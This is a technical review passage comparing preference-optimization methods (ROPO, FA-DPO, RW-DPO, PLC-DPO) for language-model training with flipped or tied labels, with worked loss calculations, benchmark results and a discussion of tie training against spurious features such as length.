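### Discarding and damping in ROPO

*ROPO* alternates between training on the current pairs and dropping those with the highest losses, a fifth of the data in the main experiments. It does not estimate the probability that a label is right. Its training loss is the DPO loss plus σ(−m), with σ(−m) given 14 times the weight. This term never exceeds 1 before weighting, so a label that strongly contradicts the model cannot dominate. The table compares the push on a single pair under three losses. Changing the learning rate would rescale a whole column, so the useful comparison is within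 each column.

| Margin for the recorded choice | DPO | Two-state, flip rate 0.1 | ROPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4.4 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| −2.2 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 2.2 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.34 |

The ROPO paper describes its loss as suppressing the gradients of uncertain samples, by which it means samples where the model contradicts the label. In the ordinary sense, the model is most uncertain when the margin is zero, and ROPO's gradient is very close to its maximum there.

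The method also exaggerates weak preferences. *ROPO* proves that the extra term alone drives the implied probability to 1 for any p above one half. This makes the term robust to random flips, since they cannot change the majority if they affect fewer than half the labels. However, the term then no longer distinguishes a p of 0.6 from a p of 0.9. With the DPO term included, the best margin for 60% agreement is 2.0, compared with log-odds of 0.41.

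ROPO's extra term cancels on balanced ties at every margin, so only its small DPO component pulls the margin towards zero. At a margin of 2.2, that pull averages 0.10, while a clean pair pushes the margin away from zero with a strength of 0.34. In plain DPO, the pull from ties is 0.40 and the push from a clean pair is 0.10, so ties restrain the model much less under ROPO.

ROPO's filtering step seldom removes a tie whose margin is near zero, because the tie's loss is about half that of a pair with a margin of −2.2. If the model has come to prefer one of two tied responses, the filter tends to unbalance the labels of such ties, as in Selective DPO. ROPO then has the model write new responses to the prompts of the dropped pairs. It pairs each new response with an original, always marks the original as better, and adds the candidate pair with the lowest loss. Once the model's responses are as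 good as the originals, this step can create new ties, all with the model's response labelled as worse.

ROPO's main results are nevertheless strong for random flips. In summarization with Mistral-7B, its win rate against the reference summaries was 79.0% with no added flips and 75.8% after the researchers flipped 40% of the labels. DPO's win rate fell from 63.0% to 49.6%. The gap between the two methods was smaller on UltraFeedback, where ROPO scored 87.7% and DPO 82.7% with 40% of the labels flipped.

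In the paper's breakdown for UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, the new loss raised the win rate by 3.7 points, filtering added 1.7, and the newly written responses lowered it by 0.4. This suggests that the new loss was the most effective component, although the paper says filtering was.

### FA-DPO and flips that depend on the pair

People may make more mistakes on some pairs than on others, for example when both responses are long. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) introduce Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO), which estimates a separate flip rate f for each pair. It calculates the average and the absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities and implicit rewards. A logistic regression turns these six numbers into f, and the policy trains on the exact loss with that f. After a warm-up for the regression, training alternates between the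 regression and the policy.

At a margin of zero, the push is 0.5 − f, where f is the flip rate. A flip rate of 0.1 gives a push of 0.4, as in the two-state example, and a flip rate of 0.5 gives no push. Above 0.5, the push changes direction, so FA-DPO can reverse the pair's labeled preference.

Xu and colleagues say that a flip rate of one half indicates inherent ambiguity and that the loss then filters out such low-margin samples automatically. The loss does filter out pairs with that estimated rate, but a low margin does not make the regression predict it. If σ(m) is 0.5, the label has a probability of 0.5 whatever f is, so the regression learns nothing from the pair, and its estimate for that pair depends on other pairs with similar features. The regression can learn a value near one half for ties only after the policy has formed margins on them, when about half the labels contradict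 those margins. Training then stops changing the margins but does not undo them.

The experiments with added flips contain few ties, because Xu and colleagues first removed UltraFeedback pairs with a score gap of 0.5 or less, which left 42,400 of 61,100 training pairs. They then generated flips with a logistic model that used the same kinds of features as FA-DPO, but they gave FA-DPO only the lengths. With 40% of labels flipped, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with FA-DPO reached 78.9% accuracy on clean test pairs, compared with 65.0% for DPO. Its win rate was 68.5%, compared with 56.1% for DPO. These systematic flips are easier to undo than random ones, because length helps predict which labels are wrong.

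The researchers kept the close pairs in training for the runs without added flips. In these runs, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model had an accuracy of 73.1% with FA-DPO and 68.2% with DPO, but the win rates were nearly equal, at 66.9% and 67.0%. The test set still excluded close pairs, so we can't tell from the accuracy gain whether the model handles ties better.

### RW-DPO and a weight for every pair

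The methods so far derive their confidence from a shared flip rate, an annotator's record or features of the pair. Reliability-Weighted DPO (RW-DPO), which Luo and colleagues published in October 2026, instead gives every pair its own adjustable weight w. The modelled probability of the recorded label is

wσ(m) + (1 − w)σ(−m).

A weight w of 1 means full trust in the label and gives the DPO loss, while a weight of 0 reverses the pair. Without a penalty on the weights, the best fit would set w to 0 wherever the model ranks a pair against its label, however slightly. RW-DPO therefore adds a penalty that depends on −log w. The penalty is zero at w = 1, rises steeply at first as w falls, and then levels off, so it remains finite at w = 0.

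Training begins with an ordinary DPO fit and all weights at 1. It then repeats these steps:

1. Divide every margin by a robust estimate of the margins' standard deviation. Without this, growing margins would make more and more labels look suspicious.
2. Keep w at exactly 1 if the model agrees with the label or contradicts it only mildly. In the language-model runs, "mildly" meant by less than 0.85 standard deviations on the first pass. For stronger contradictions, lower w by a formula.
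3. Train the policy with the new weights.

A lower weight makes the next reduction easier, so under some settings the weight of a contradicted pair falls all the way to 0. Under the language-model settings, the weight settles at about 0.64 for a label that the model contradicts by two standard deviations, and at about 0.54 for even the most extreme contradiction. Even a weight of 0.64 reduces a contradicted label's effect on training by at least 72%.

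The language-model experiment used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs. A reward model compared each trained policy with one trained by DPO on the unflipped labels:

| Labels flipped | DPO | rDPO, given the true flip rate | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9% | 49.4% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 46.6% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 40.0% | 55.1% |

RW-DPO had about the same average as PLC-DPO, but it lowered the weight of only 30 to 31% of the flipped pairs, along with 11 to 13% of the others. It also scored 52.8% when no labels had been flipped, so the researchers' flips cannot fully explain its lead over DPO. Lowering the weights may also help with mistakes or close pairs in the original data.

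In simulations that flipped labels only on pairs with a clear preference, RW-DPO found 95% of the flips and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the clean pairs. The contrast is consistent with the limit on what can be detected from a single label.

Luo and colleagues equate a genuine tie with a weight of one half, but their update does not give ties that weight. A margin of zero does not contradict the label, so the weight stays at exactly 1 and the tie gets DPO's full gradient of 0.5 with respect to the margin. The penalty does not favour one half over nearby values. Luo and colleagues leave ties for future work.

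Balanced labels can even stop restraining the margin. For example, two similar ties with opposite labels may share a margin of 2.2 and a standard deviation of 1.1. The label that agrees with the model keeps its full weight and pushes the margin outward with a strength of 0.10. The opposite label has a weight of 0.64 and pulls the margin back with a strength of 0.06. The net effect is to push the margin further from zero, whereas plain DPO would pull it back.

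### Ignoring a pair or training it towards equality

Suppose a developer overrides the update and sets the weight of a known tie to one half. The loss becomes

−log[½σ(m) + ½σ(−m)] = log 2,

because σ(m) and σ(−m) always add up to 1. The loss is the same at every margin and has no gradient. A soft label of one half puts the halves outside the logarithms:

−½ log σ(m) − ½ log σ(−m).

The soft-label loss, like the tie losses in DPO-RK and DPO-D, pushes the margin toward zero. If training on other pairs has moved the margin to 2.2, the soft label pushes it back with a gradient of magnitude 0.40 with respect to the margin, while the weight of one half has no effect.

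A weight of one half treats the label as uninformative, while a tie loss treats the two responses as known to be equal. The weight of one half is right when an annotator clicked at random or could not tell whether the cold-water method gives a soft yolk. In those cases the true p may still be 0.9, and a tie loss would teach the model to be indifferent to a real difference in quality. The tie loss is right for A and its rewording, where any preference the model develops is a mistake. It also suits a split pair if the developer wants to serve the average judge. Christiano and colleagues made the same distinction in 2017 with separate "tie" and "can't tell" buttons.

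A developer often can't tell which pairs in a doubtful group are ties. Suppose some are exact ties, the others have a p of 0.9, and training on other data gives every pair a margin of 2.2, in the right direction wherever a preference exists. If the developer ignores the group, the expected loss on honest labels is 0.33 for each real preference and 1.20 for each tie. If the developer trains the group towards equality, the expected loss is 0.69 for every pair. Training towards equality is therefore better when more than about 42% of the group are ties. If the model's margins on the ties are only 1, the break-even share rises to about 75%, because there is less false confidence to remove.

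## Does routing each pair as clean, flipped or tied work?

Routing usually produces a better model than plain DPO, but it is unclear how much of the gain comes from sorting the pairs correctly. PLC-DPO, the routing method Cho and colleagues published in August 2026, gives each pair three routing weights, one each for treating it as clean, flipped or tied. It recalculates these weights from the model's margin whenever the pair comes up in training. The tied treatment has little influence on any single pair. In a later test by the developers of a rival method, PLC-DPO performed as well as the rival, although PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than expected by chance.

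### From one margin to three losses

PLC-DPO starts from the DPO margin m in favour of the recorded choice, so it adds almost nothing to training time. It first compares m with the margins of recent pairs:

z = (m − μ)/s,

where μ and s are running estimates of the mean and standard deviation. It then computes three scores:

- clean: log(a₁) + z/0.55
- flip: log(a₂) − z/0.55
- tie: log(a₃) − |z|/1.15

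The a's are starting weights. PLC-DPO takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the three exponentials, so the routing weights add up to 1. A margin well above average favours the clean state, a margin well below average favours the flip state, and the tie state gets its largest weight near the average.

Each state has its own loss:

- clean: −log σ(m), the ordinary DPO loss
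- flip: −log σ(−m), the DPO loss for the reversed pair
- tie: log(1 + e^|m|), which is lowest at m = 0

The routed loss averages these three losses using the routing weights. PLC-DPO holds those weights fixed during each training step, so the model cannot lower its loss by changing how it sorts the pair.

Early margins contain little information, so the first 7% of training is plain DPO. After this warm-up, the maximum correction strength γ rises to 0.85. A confidence gate then scales the correction for each pair by

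C = [(largest routing weight − 1/3) / (2/3)]^0.8,

which is 0 when the three weights are equal and 1 when one state has all the weight. The final loss is (1 − γC) times the DPO loss plus γC times the routed loss.

These constants come from the "aggressive" preset, which Cho and colleagues used for their main experiments. They hold the starting weights fixed but do not give their values, so the calculations below assume that all three are equal.

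### One pair through the calculation

Suppose the vague egg answer was recorded by mistake as better than A. Recent margins average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and γ has reached 0.85. The model scores A slightly higher, so m is −0.2 and z is −1.

The three scores are −1.82 for clean, 1.82 for flip and −0.87 for tie, which give routing weights of 2%, 91% and 6%. The gate is 0.90, so γC is 0.76, and the remaining 24% of the loss is plain DPO. In total, the reversed direction gets about 70% of the pair's loss, the recorded direction 26% and the tie loss 5%. Plain DPO would push the margin toward the recorded choice with a strength of 0.55, whereas PLC-DPO pushes it the other way with a strength of 0.15.

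The table repeats the calculation for other margins. A positive push favours the recorded choice.

| Margin m | z | Clean, flip and tie weights | γC | Push, PLC-DPO | Push, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2 | 99%, 0%, 0% | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0 | −0.5 | 11%, 70%, 18% | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| −0.2 | −1 | 2%, 91%, 6% | 0.76 | −0.15 | 0.55 |
| −0.6 | −2 | 0%, 99%, 0% | 0.84 | −0.19 | 0.65 |

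PLC-DPO can therefore reverse a pair, which the two-state methods do not do when their assumed flip rate is below one half. But at least 15% of every pair's loss remains plain DPO, so training pushes a reversed pair's margin no lower than about −1.7.

### How little the tie loss can do

Because z measures the distance from the average margin, the tie weight peaks at that average, m = 0.2 in the example, rather than at zero. A pair with a margin of zero therefore looks like a probable flip. PLC-DPO pushes that pair only weakly, mainly because the clean and flip losses nearly cancel. RW-DPO also divides by the spread of the margins but does not subtract the average, so a negative value still means that the model contradicts the label.

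With equal starting weights, the tie weight cannot exceed one third. The exponentials of the clean and flip scores multiply to 1, so their sum is at least 2, while the exponential of the tie score is at most 1. The tie weight reaches one third only at z = 0, where the evidence for a tie is strongest. At that point all three weights are equal, the gate is zero and the pair gets the plain DPO loss instead of being treated as a tie.

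Away from that point, the gate opens but the tie weight falls. With the constants above, the tie loss peaks at about 10% of a pair's total loss, when z is about ±0.45. The maximum tie weight depends on the starting weights and equals a₃/(a₃ + 2√(a₁a₂)). For example, starting weights of 80% clean, 10% flip and 10% tie would lower it from 33% to 15%.

The tie loss equals the larger of the two directional losses, which is the flip loss when m is positive and the clean loss when m is negative. The two losses meet at zero with slopes of +½ and −½, so the tie loss has a kink there, while a soft label of one half gives a smooth curve that is flat at zero. At a margin of 0.1, the tie loss pulls the margin back toward zero with a strength of 0.52, compared with 0.02 for the soft label. The kink can hold a margin at exactly zero, but only if the tie loss can offset the net push from the other losses.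 In the example with m = 0, the net push is 0.08 and the tie loss can offset only 0.05, so the margin moves away from zero.

A stronger tie loss would be risky because the tie state also covers pairs the model hasn't learned enough to rank. If the model has learned nothing about cooking rice yet, for example, a clean pair on that subject may have a margin close to average and get the same routing weights as a real tie. The gate protects such a pair by returning to DPO, but it must do the same for a real tie with the same margin.

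### Results on 57 combinations

Cho and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral) on four preference data sets and tested them on up to seven benchmarks, for a total of 57 combinations of model, data set and benchmark. A public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, compared each model's answers with those of a DPO model trained on the same data, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement over DPO.

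| Training data | Combinations | PLC-DPO | rDPO | ROPO | RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 21 | 60.7% | 45.4% | 59.6% | 48.0% |
| HH-Golden | 15 | 74.3% | 78.9% | 39.0% | 50.4% |
| Nectar-60k | 14 | 50.6% | 49.2% | 34.6% | 49.9% |
| ORPO-mix-40k | 7 | 50.2% | 48.1% | 48.9% | 48.8% |
| All | 57 | 60.5% | 55.5% | 46.7% | 49.2% |

Two other methods, Dr. DPO and γ-PO, averaged 50.3% and 49.7%. PLC-DPO was first or second among all six methods on every data set. It beat DPO on UltraFeedback and HH-Golden, a version of Anthropic's dialogue data with better chosen responses, and was about level with DPO on the other two data sets. rDPO was second overall, 5 points behind PLC-DPO, because of its result on HH-Golden. ROPO was nearly as good as PLC-DPO on UltraFeedback but did badly on two other data sets.

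Which method the PLC-DPO paper used as its rDPO baseline is unclear. Chowdhury and colleagues gave that name to their correction for a known flip rate, but the paper's list of baselines cites *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). That method adds a multiple of the difference in length between the chosen and rejected responses to the DPO margin. The added term weakens the training signal from pairs whose chosen response is longer and does not address flipped labels.

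The results fit the length method somewhat better. A correction for flips should have an advantage over DPO when 30% of labels are flipped, but this rDPO won only 48.1% of comparisons against DPO on Nectar-60k and 41.5% on ORPO-mix-40k. The citation could still be a mistake. If it is correct, the second-best method in the main comparison was not designed for noisy labels, and the paper does not directly compare its method with Chowdhury and colleagues' method.

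Individual results are noisy because each of the 57 comes from a single training run. The Vicuna benchmark has only 80 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 5.6 points. When Cho and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback with three random seeds, PLC-DPO scored 59.4% on AlpacaEval 2, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and 66.3% on Vicuna, with a standard deviation of 7.0. The reference DPO run was not unusually weak, since the other DPO runs also lost to it.

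The size of the gain depends on the judge. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, PLC-DPO scored 61.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and 76.9% on Vicuna with the Skywork judge. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, it scored 56.8% on a sample of 200 AlpacaEval 2 prompts and 61.3% on Vicuna. ROPO scored 56.5% and 55.0% with Claude, so PLC-DPO led it by only half a win on the AlpacaEval 2 sample.

### Adding flips and ties

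To test the method on flipped labels, Cho and colleagues swapped the two responses at random in 5% to 30% of the training pairs. Using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, they compared each method on Vicuna with DPO trained on the original labels. PLC-DPO won 66.9% of comparisons both with no added flips and with 5% of the labels flipped, 65.6% with 10%, 71.3% with 20% and 61.9% with 30%. ROPO was second throughout. With 30% flipped, it won 56.9%, while the other methods fell below 40%.

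ROPO came closer to PLC-DPO on the other data sets, where both were compared against DPO trained on the same flipped labels. At a flip rate of 20%, both had a win rate of 56.5% on Nectar-60k, and ROPO led by 62.0% to 60.5% on ORPO-mix-40k. At 30%, PLC-DPO led by 72.3% to 69.3% on Nectar-60k and by 69.5% to 68.7% on ORPO-mix-40k.

The test with added ties replaced up to 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs of responses that had equal scores, in random order. The table shows the average win rate on three benchmarks against DPO trained on the same mixture:

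| Share of added ties | PLC-DPO | RE-PO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.3% | 46.8% |
| 5% | 60.7% | 45.1% |
| 10% | 59.7% | 44.9% |
| 20% | 64.4% | 51.3% |
| 30% | 68.5% | 51.6% |

PLC-DPO's advantage grew, but the DPO model it was compared with also changed in every row. If ties made DPO worse, PLC-DPO's win rate would rise even if its own answers stayed the same or got slightly worse. Comparing every model with one DPO model trained on the original data would show how much of the rise came from changes in PLC-DPO and how much from changes in DPO.

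The comparison with RE-PO, Cao and colleagues' two-state method, does not isolate the effect of the tie state either. PLC-DPO led RE-PO by 11.5 points with no added ties and by 16.9 points with 30% added ties, so the added ties can account for at most about a third of the larger lead. A better control would be PLC-DPO without its tie state, trained on the same mixtures.

### Does the tie weight find ties?

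The tie weight is higher on ties, but only slightly. Cho and colleagues used a PLC-DPO model trained on the original UltraFeedback data to score 3,567 equal-score pairs and 8,445 ordinary ones, with no further training. These were the average routing weights:

| State | Equal-score pairs | Ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 71.1% | 78.9% |
| Flip | 19.4% | 12.7% |
| Tie | 9.4% | 8.4% |

The flip weight rose by nearly seven points and the tie weight by one. The flip weight was also better at detecting equal-score pairs. It was higher for a randomly chosen equal-score pair than for an ordinary pair 65.9% of the time, compared with 61.9% for the tie weight. This makes sense if the model already ranks one tied response above the other, since about half the arbitrary labels then look like flips.

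The results were similar on MultiPref, where several people judged each pair. The average tie weight was 0.081 on pairs with unanimous judges, 0.090 on pairs with divided judges and 0.100 on pairs where "tie" was the most common vote. Each group has more than a thousand pairs, and these differences are not due to chance. But even in the last group, PLC-DPO gave an average of 90% of the routing weight to clean and flipped combined. The average for divided pairs also falls between the other two, so the tie weight cannot separate divided pairs from ties.

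Cho and colleagues report another sign that routing neutralises ties. After training with 5% added ties, the clean weight minus the flip weight was 4.5 times smaller on those pairs. If this figure is an average over pairs, it may be weak evidence about any single tie. With labels in random order, the average would be zero even if routing confidently marked half the ties as clean and the other half as flipped.

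### What each part contributes

Cho and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. They used the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on UltraFeedback without added flips or ties, and averaged its win rate against DPO on four benchmarks:

| Version | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Full PLC-DPO | 58.97% |
| Without the tie state | 57.56% |
| Without the running mean and standard deviation | 57.52% |
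| Only reducing the weight of uncertain pairs | 53.42% |
| Without the flip state | 51.62% |
| Without the warm-up and gate | 48.93% |

Removing the tie state lowered the score by 1.4 points, which is within the variation between training runs. On Vicuna, the drop was one prompt out of 80. Removing the flip state lowered the score by more than seven points and eliminated most of the gain over DPO.

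According to the paper, the full method showed the clearest trend across components on these four benchmarks. The same PLC-DPO model lost to DPO on two of the benchmarks left out, with win rates of 42.5% on MT-Bench and 45.8% on HH-RLHF. The average therefore overstates how well the full method does on this model, and perhaps also how much its components contribute.

The gate seems to matter more than the warm-up. In a separate test with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, skipping the warm-up but keeping the gate gave a win rate of 57.9%, compared with 58.3% for the default settings. All 24 settings in that test beat DPO, with win rates between 52.9% and 64.4%, so the method's advantage does not depend on one particular choice of constants.

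### A test by the developers of a rival

Luo and colleagues tested PLC-DPO alongside their own method, RW-DPO, in their language-model experiment. They used PLC-DPO's training recipe, evaluation code and released preset, trained for two passes over the data and repeated each run with three seeds. The win rates are again against DPO trained on unflipped labels.

They also measured which pairs received each method's correction. For PLC-DPO, the correction is the part of a pair's loss that goes to the reversed label. For RW-DPO, it is how far the pair's reliability weight falls below 1.

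| Labels flipped | Win rate, PLC-DPO | Win rate, RW-DPO | Correction on flipped pairs, PLC-DPO | Correction on flipped pairs, RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53.8% | 52.8% | | |
| 10% | 53.7% | 53.4% | 10% | 26% |
| 20% | 54.2% | 53.7% | 20% | 43% |
| 30% | 54.0% | 55.1% | 30% | 51% |

Over the three rows with flips, win rates averaged 54.0% for PLC-DPO and 54.1% for RW-DPO. PLC-DPO put about 11% of the loss on reversed labels, but flipped pairs received the same share of this correction as they would have if it had been placed at random. RW-DPO put only 3% to 5% of the loss on reversed labels, but a larger share of that correction went to flipped pairs.

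Luo and colleagues chose the main threshold for their own method, RW-DPO, on one of the benchmark's settings, but left PLC-DPO at its preset. They chose the threshold by validation loss, not win rate. The two methods still had equal win rates, so any advantage from this choice did not put RW-DPO ahead.

The same paper also includes simulations in which each pair has a known true margin and the model is a weighted sum of features. In one, flips occurred only on pairs where at least 97% of honest judges would agree. PLC-DPO does not flag pairs itself, so Luo and colleagues counted a pair as flagged when "flip" had the largest of its three weights. This rule is harsh on a method that only mixes losses. By this measure, PLC-DPO found 99% of the flips but also flagged 15% of the clean pairs, so only 35% of the labels it flagged were actually flipped. RW-DPO found slightly fewer of the flips, but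 91% of its flags were correct.

Those extra flags did limited damage. The angle between the estimated and true preference directions was 6.4° for PLC-DPO and 5.3° for RW-DPO, compared with 8.6° for DPO. With random flips, the relative errors were 0.394 for PLC-DPO, 0.381 for RW-DPO and 0.632 for DPO. With no flips, both corrected methods had larger errors than DPO, at 0.250 for PLC-DPO and 0.178 for RW-DPO, compared with 0.162. Every method was tuned using clean validation labels, which few developers have.

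### Why the two papers disagree about finding flips

Cho and colleagues detected flipped pairs much better in their own test. With 20% of labels flipped, the average flip weight was 0.473 on flipped pairs and 0.197 on the others. The AUROC was 0.731, which is the chance that a randomly chosen flipped pair has a higher flip weight than a randomly chosen unflipped one. Guessing would score 0.5.

The studies computed routing weights at different times, which may explain much of the conflict. Cho and colleagues accumulated the weights over a single pass through the data. The model had not yet trained on a pair when it was routed, so the margin was independent of that pair's label. Luo and colleagues recalculated PLC-DPO's weights from the final model, which had trained on every label twice. Training on a flipped label moves the margin toward that label, which can hide the flip. For RW-DPO, they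 used the weights from the second pass, when the model had trained on each label only once. The comparison of correction shares is therefore somewhat unfair to PLC-DPO.

The amount of data may matter too. Luo and colleagues used about a third of UltraFeedback. They also used a small model, and Cho and colleagues suggest that larger models give more accurate margins for routing.

But the PLC-DPO paper also contains much weaker detection scores. When the researchers placed the flips on what they call hard pairs, the AUROC for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was 0.293 with 5% of labels flipped, 0.368 with 10%, 0.493 with 20% and 0.592 with 30%. At the two lowest rates, flipped pairs tended to have lower flip weights than the others. At 5%, "flip" was the largest weight on 26% of all pairs, so at least four in five of those pairs had no added flip. Cho and colleagues call this a diagnostic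 and not a measure of accuracy, since some of the other labels were surely wrong from the start. The results still show that the score of 0.731 depends on which labels are flipped.

### Finding flips or softening everything?

PLC-DPO scored about 54% in Luo and colleagues' test even with no added flips, so finding added flips cannot explain all of its gain. The same is true of RW-DPO. PLC-DPO may have corrected errors in the original data, but its models agreed with the unflipped labels on held-out pairs less often than DPO's did (62.4% against 65.2%, averaged over the three flip rates).

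Softening every label equally does not explain the gain either. At a flip rate of 10%, conservative DPO (cDPO) puts 10% of every pair's loss on the reversed label, which is almost the same average correction as in PLC-DPO. But cDPO's win rate was 43.9%, below DPO's 45.9% and PLC-DPO's 53.7%, so how the correction is distributed across pairs must matter.

PLC-DPO adjusts each pair's training signal according to its margin. It mostly leaves alone pairs the model already orders as recorded, and weakens or reverses those with the strongest effect in DPO. Some of those pairs are flipped, some are ties with arbitrary labels, and others are correctly labeled but hard for the model. Gao and colleagues raised win rates by dropping the hardest half of the data, most of which did not seem to be mislabeled. RW-DPO and ROPO also weaken labels that disagree with the model's ordering, and both came close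 to PLC-DPO on UltraFeedback.

A test on Anthropic's original dialogue data fits this explanation. Many of its responses are worse than what the starting model could already write, so learning from the labels eventually made every method's model worse. PLC-DPO's model took the longest to decline. After 45% of training, its win rate on prompts from that data was 87.8%, compared with 62.0% to 73.8% for the other methods. When the model is better than the data, a method that relies more on the model than on the data has an advantage, whether or not the labels are right.

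Some evidence still suggests that PLC-DPO detects flipped pairs. In Luo and colleagues' test, DPO lost 15.5 points as the flip rate rose from 0% to 30%, while PLC-DPO lost nothing, so it must have reduced the effect of the added flips at some point in training. In the component test, reducing the weight of uncertain pairs without reversing any gave 53.4%, against 59.0% for the full method. If researchers recorded the routing weights used during training, they could check whether the method was correcting flipped pairs.

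### When a model confirms its own errors

Routing uses the model's current preferences to decide which labels to trust, so an early mistake can reinforce itself. Suppose training on other pairs has given two similar ties with opposite labels the same margin of 0.6 in favour of one response. With the average and spread from the worked example, PLC-DPO routes the label that agrees with the model as clean and the other as flipped. Both labels then push the margin further from zero, with an average strength of 0.24. In plain DPO, the two labels would together pull it back towards zero with a strength of 0.15. If the average and spread stayed the same, the PLC-DPO margin would settle at about 2.5, which gives one of two equal responses a 92% win probability.

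Cho and colleagues rely on the warm-up, the gate and the frozen reference model to limit this risk. In their run with 20% of labels flipped, only 1.9% of the total correction happened in the first fifth of training. When they extended the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training, the detection score hardly changed (0.734 against 0.731) and the average win rate rose from 71.0% to 73.6%. These results are reassuring for random flips, but random flips mostly weaken what a model learns without pointing it in a wrong direction, so they are an easy test of whether the method avoids self-confirmation.

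They also compared the flip weight with the preferences of a separate reward model on 8,000 held-out pairs with no added flips. The reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels, and the flip weight predicted these disagreements with an AUROC of 0.779. The routing thus correlates with a signal from outside the policy. However, the reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2, which also judged most of the benchmarks. If it shares a bias with the policy, such as a preference for longer answers, reversing the labels it disagrees with would raise both the detection score and the win rate.

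Luo and colleagues simulated a harder case, in which flips depend on a feature unrelated to the true preference and bias the direction that DPO learns. The table shows the angle between the learned and true directions. For a model trained on the correct labels, this angle was 8.8°.

| Labels flipped | DPO | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.9° | 14.6° | 13.9° |
| 20% | 24.3° | 22.6° | 21.5° |
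| 30% | 37.0° | 36.3° | 35.8° |
| 40% | 58.2° | 58.8° | 58.6° |

Both corrections helped when DPO was already roughly right, but they helped less as its error grew. At 40%, both made the direction very slightly worse. A longer warm-up would not help there, because the warm-up is plain DPO and learns the same wrong direction from the same labels. The developer would need some labels from judges who do not share the bias.

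## Can tied pairs teach a model what to ignore?

In controlled experiments, tied pairs can teach a model what to ignore. If two answers are equally good but differ in length, a model can score them equally only by giving length little weight. Tie training therefore adds tied pairs with balanced labels to the ordinary training pairs and leaves the DPO loss unchanged. In simulations and on a small language model, it made choices much more accurate when misleading correlations disappeared or reversed. It is still unknown whether tie training also helps with the biases in natural preference data.

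Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML. They divide the features of a response into causal features, which determine how good it is, and spurious features, such as length or flattery, which correlate with being preferred in the training data but do not make a response better. This division assumes that changing only the spurious features would not change people's preferences. Where to draw the line is partly the developer's decision, since some readers do want long answers.

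### A two-feature example

Suppose a model computes its margin as *a* times the lead in quality plus *b* times the lead in length. The training data contain two kinds of pair in equal numbers. In the first, the better answer leads by 2 in quality and both answers are equally long. In the second, the better answer leads by 1 in both quality and length. The judges always recognise the better answer and ignore length, but they accidentally record the wrong label for 27% of the pairs of each kind.

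The best margin is then log(73/27), or about 1, for every pair. The first kind requires 2a = 1 and the second requires a + b = 1, so both weights are 0.5. Length gets as much weight as quality because it helps account for a lead of 1 winning as often as a lead of 2. More labels of the same sort would not change the weights, which already fit them as well as possible. If the model later compares a good answer with one that is worse by 1 and longer by 2, the margin is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so it scores the worse answer higher.

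With one tie added for every two ordinary pairs, the best weights for the whole mixture are 0.56 for quality and 0.20 for length. The tied answers are equal in quality and differ by 1 in length, so their margin is b or −b, and balanced labels pull b towards zero. The margin in the last comparison rises to about 0.2, which is enough to pick the better answer. If the tied answers differ by 2 in length, the weight on length falls to 0.07.

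The spurious weight in this example comes from the way the judges err. If their choices followed Bradley-Terry with a weight of 0.5 on quality, the better answer would win 73% of the time when it led by 2 in quality and 62% when it led by 1. The best margins would then be 1 and 0.5, and the best weight on length would be zero even without tied pairs.

### What the theorems assume

The theorems apply to log-linear policies, in which a response's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features plus a constant for the prompt. They also assume that margins stay close to zero, where a simple quadratic approximates the DPO loss well. Let Δφ be the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's, μ the average of Δφ, and Σ the average of Δφ Δφᵀ. Training on unlimited data then changes the weights by

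θ = (2/β) Σ⁻¹ μ.

Moya and colleagues prove that the spurious part of θ is not zero if there is mean bias or leakage, unless the two effects cancel exactly. Mean bias means that chosen responses have more of a spurious feature on average. Leakage means that differences in spurious features correlate with differences in causal ones.

Because of those exceptions, the theorem does not show that honest preferences always leave spurious weight at the end of training. In the 73% and 62% version of the example, chosen answers are longer on average and length correlates with quality, yet the exact DPO optimum puts no weight on length. Honest preferences can still produce spurious weight during training, because mean bias moves the spurious weights from the first step. In one of the paper's simulations, where the labels followed Bradley-Terry on causal features alone, the spurious weights overshot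 the predicted value and then drifted down, but were still above it after 15,000 steps. Language model training usually stops long before it reaches an optimum, so the early effect may matter more in practice.

A second theorem splits the shortfall at deployment into estimation error, which shrinks as the training set grows, and error from a change in the data, which does not. This result also requires bounded features and weights, and a limit on how much more the features may vary at deployment than in training. Spurious weights do no harm while the correlations hold, but they lower the margin on better responses when the correlations change in an unfavourable direction.

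The third theorem shows that training on ties can shrink the spurious weights, measured by how much those weights contribute to the variation in margins. The tied responses must match in every causal feature and differ in spurious ones, and their labels must be random. The proof also requires that mixing in the ties not strengthen the combined effect of mean bias and leakage, a condition the paper states in an appendix. This condition always holds when causal and spurious differences are uncorrelated, but it can fail when they are correlated.

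In the simplest case, every spurious feature varies equally and independently. Let t be the share of ties, v the variance of spurious differences in ordinary pairs and u their variance in ties. The spurious weights shrink at least to a fraction

(1 − t)v / [(1 − t)v + tu]

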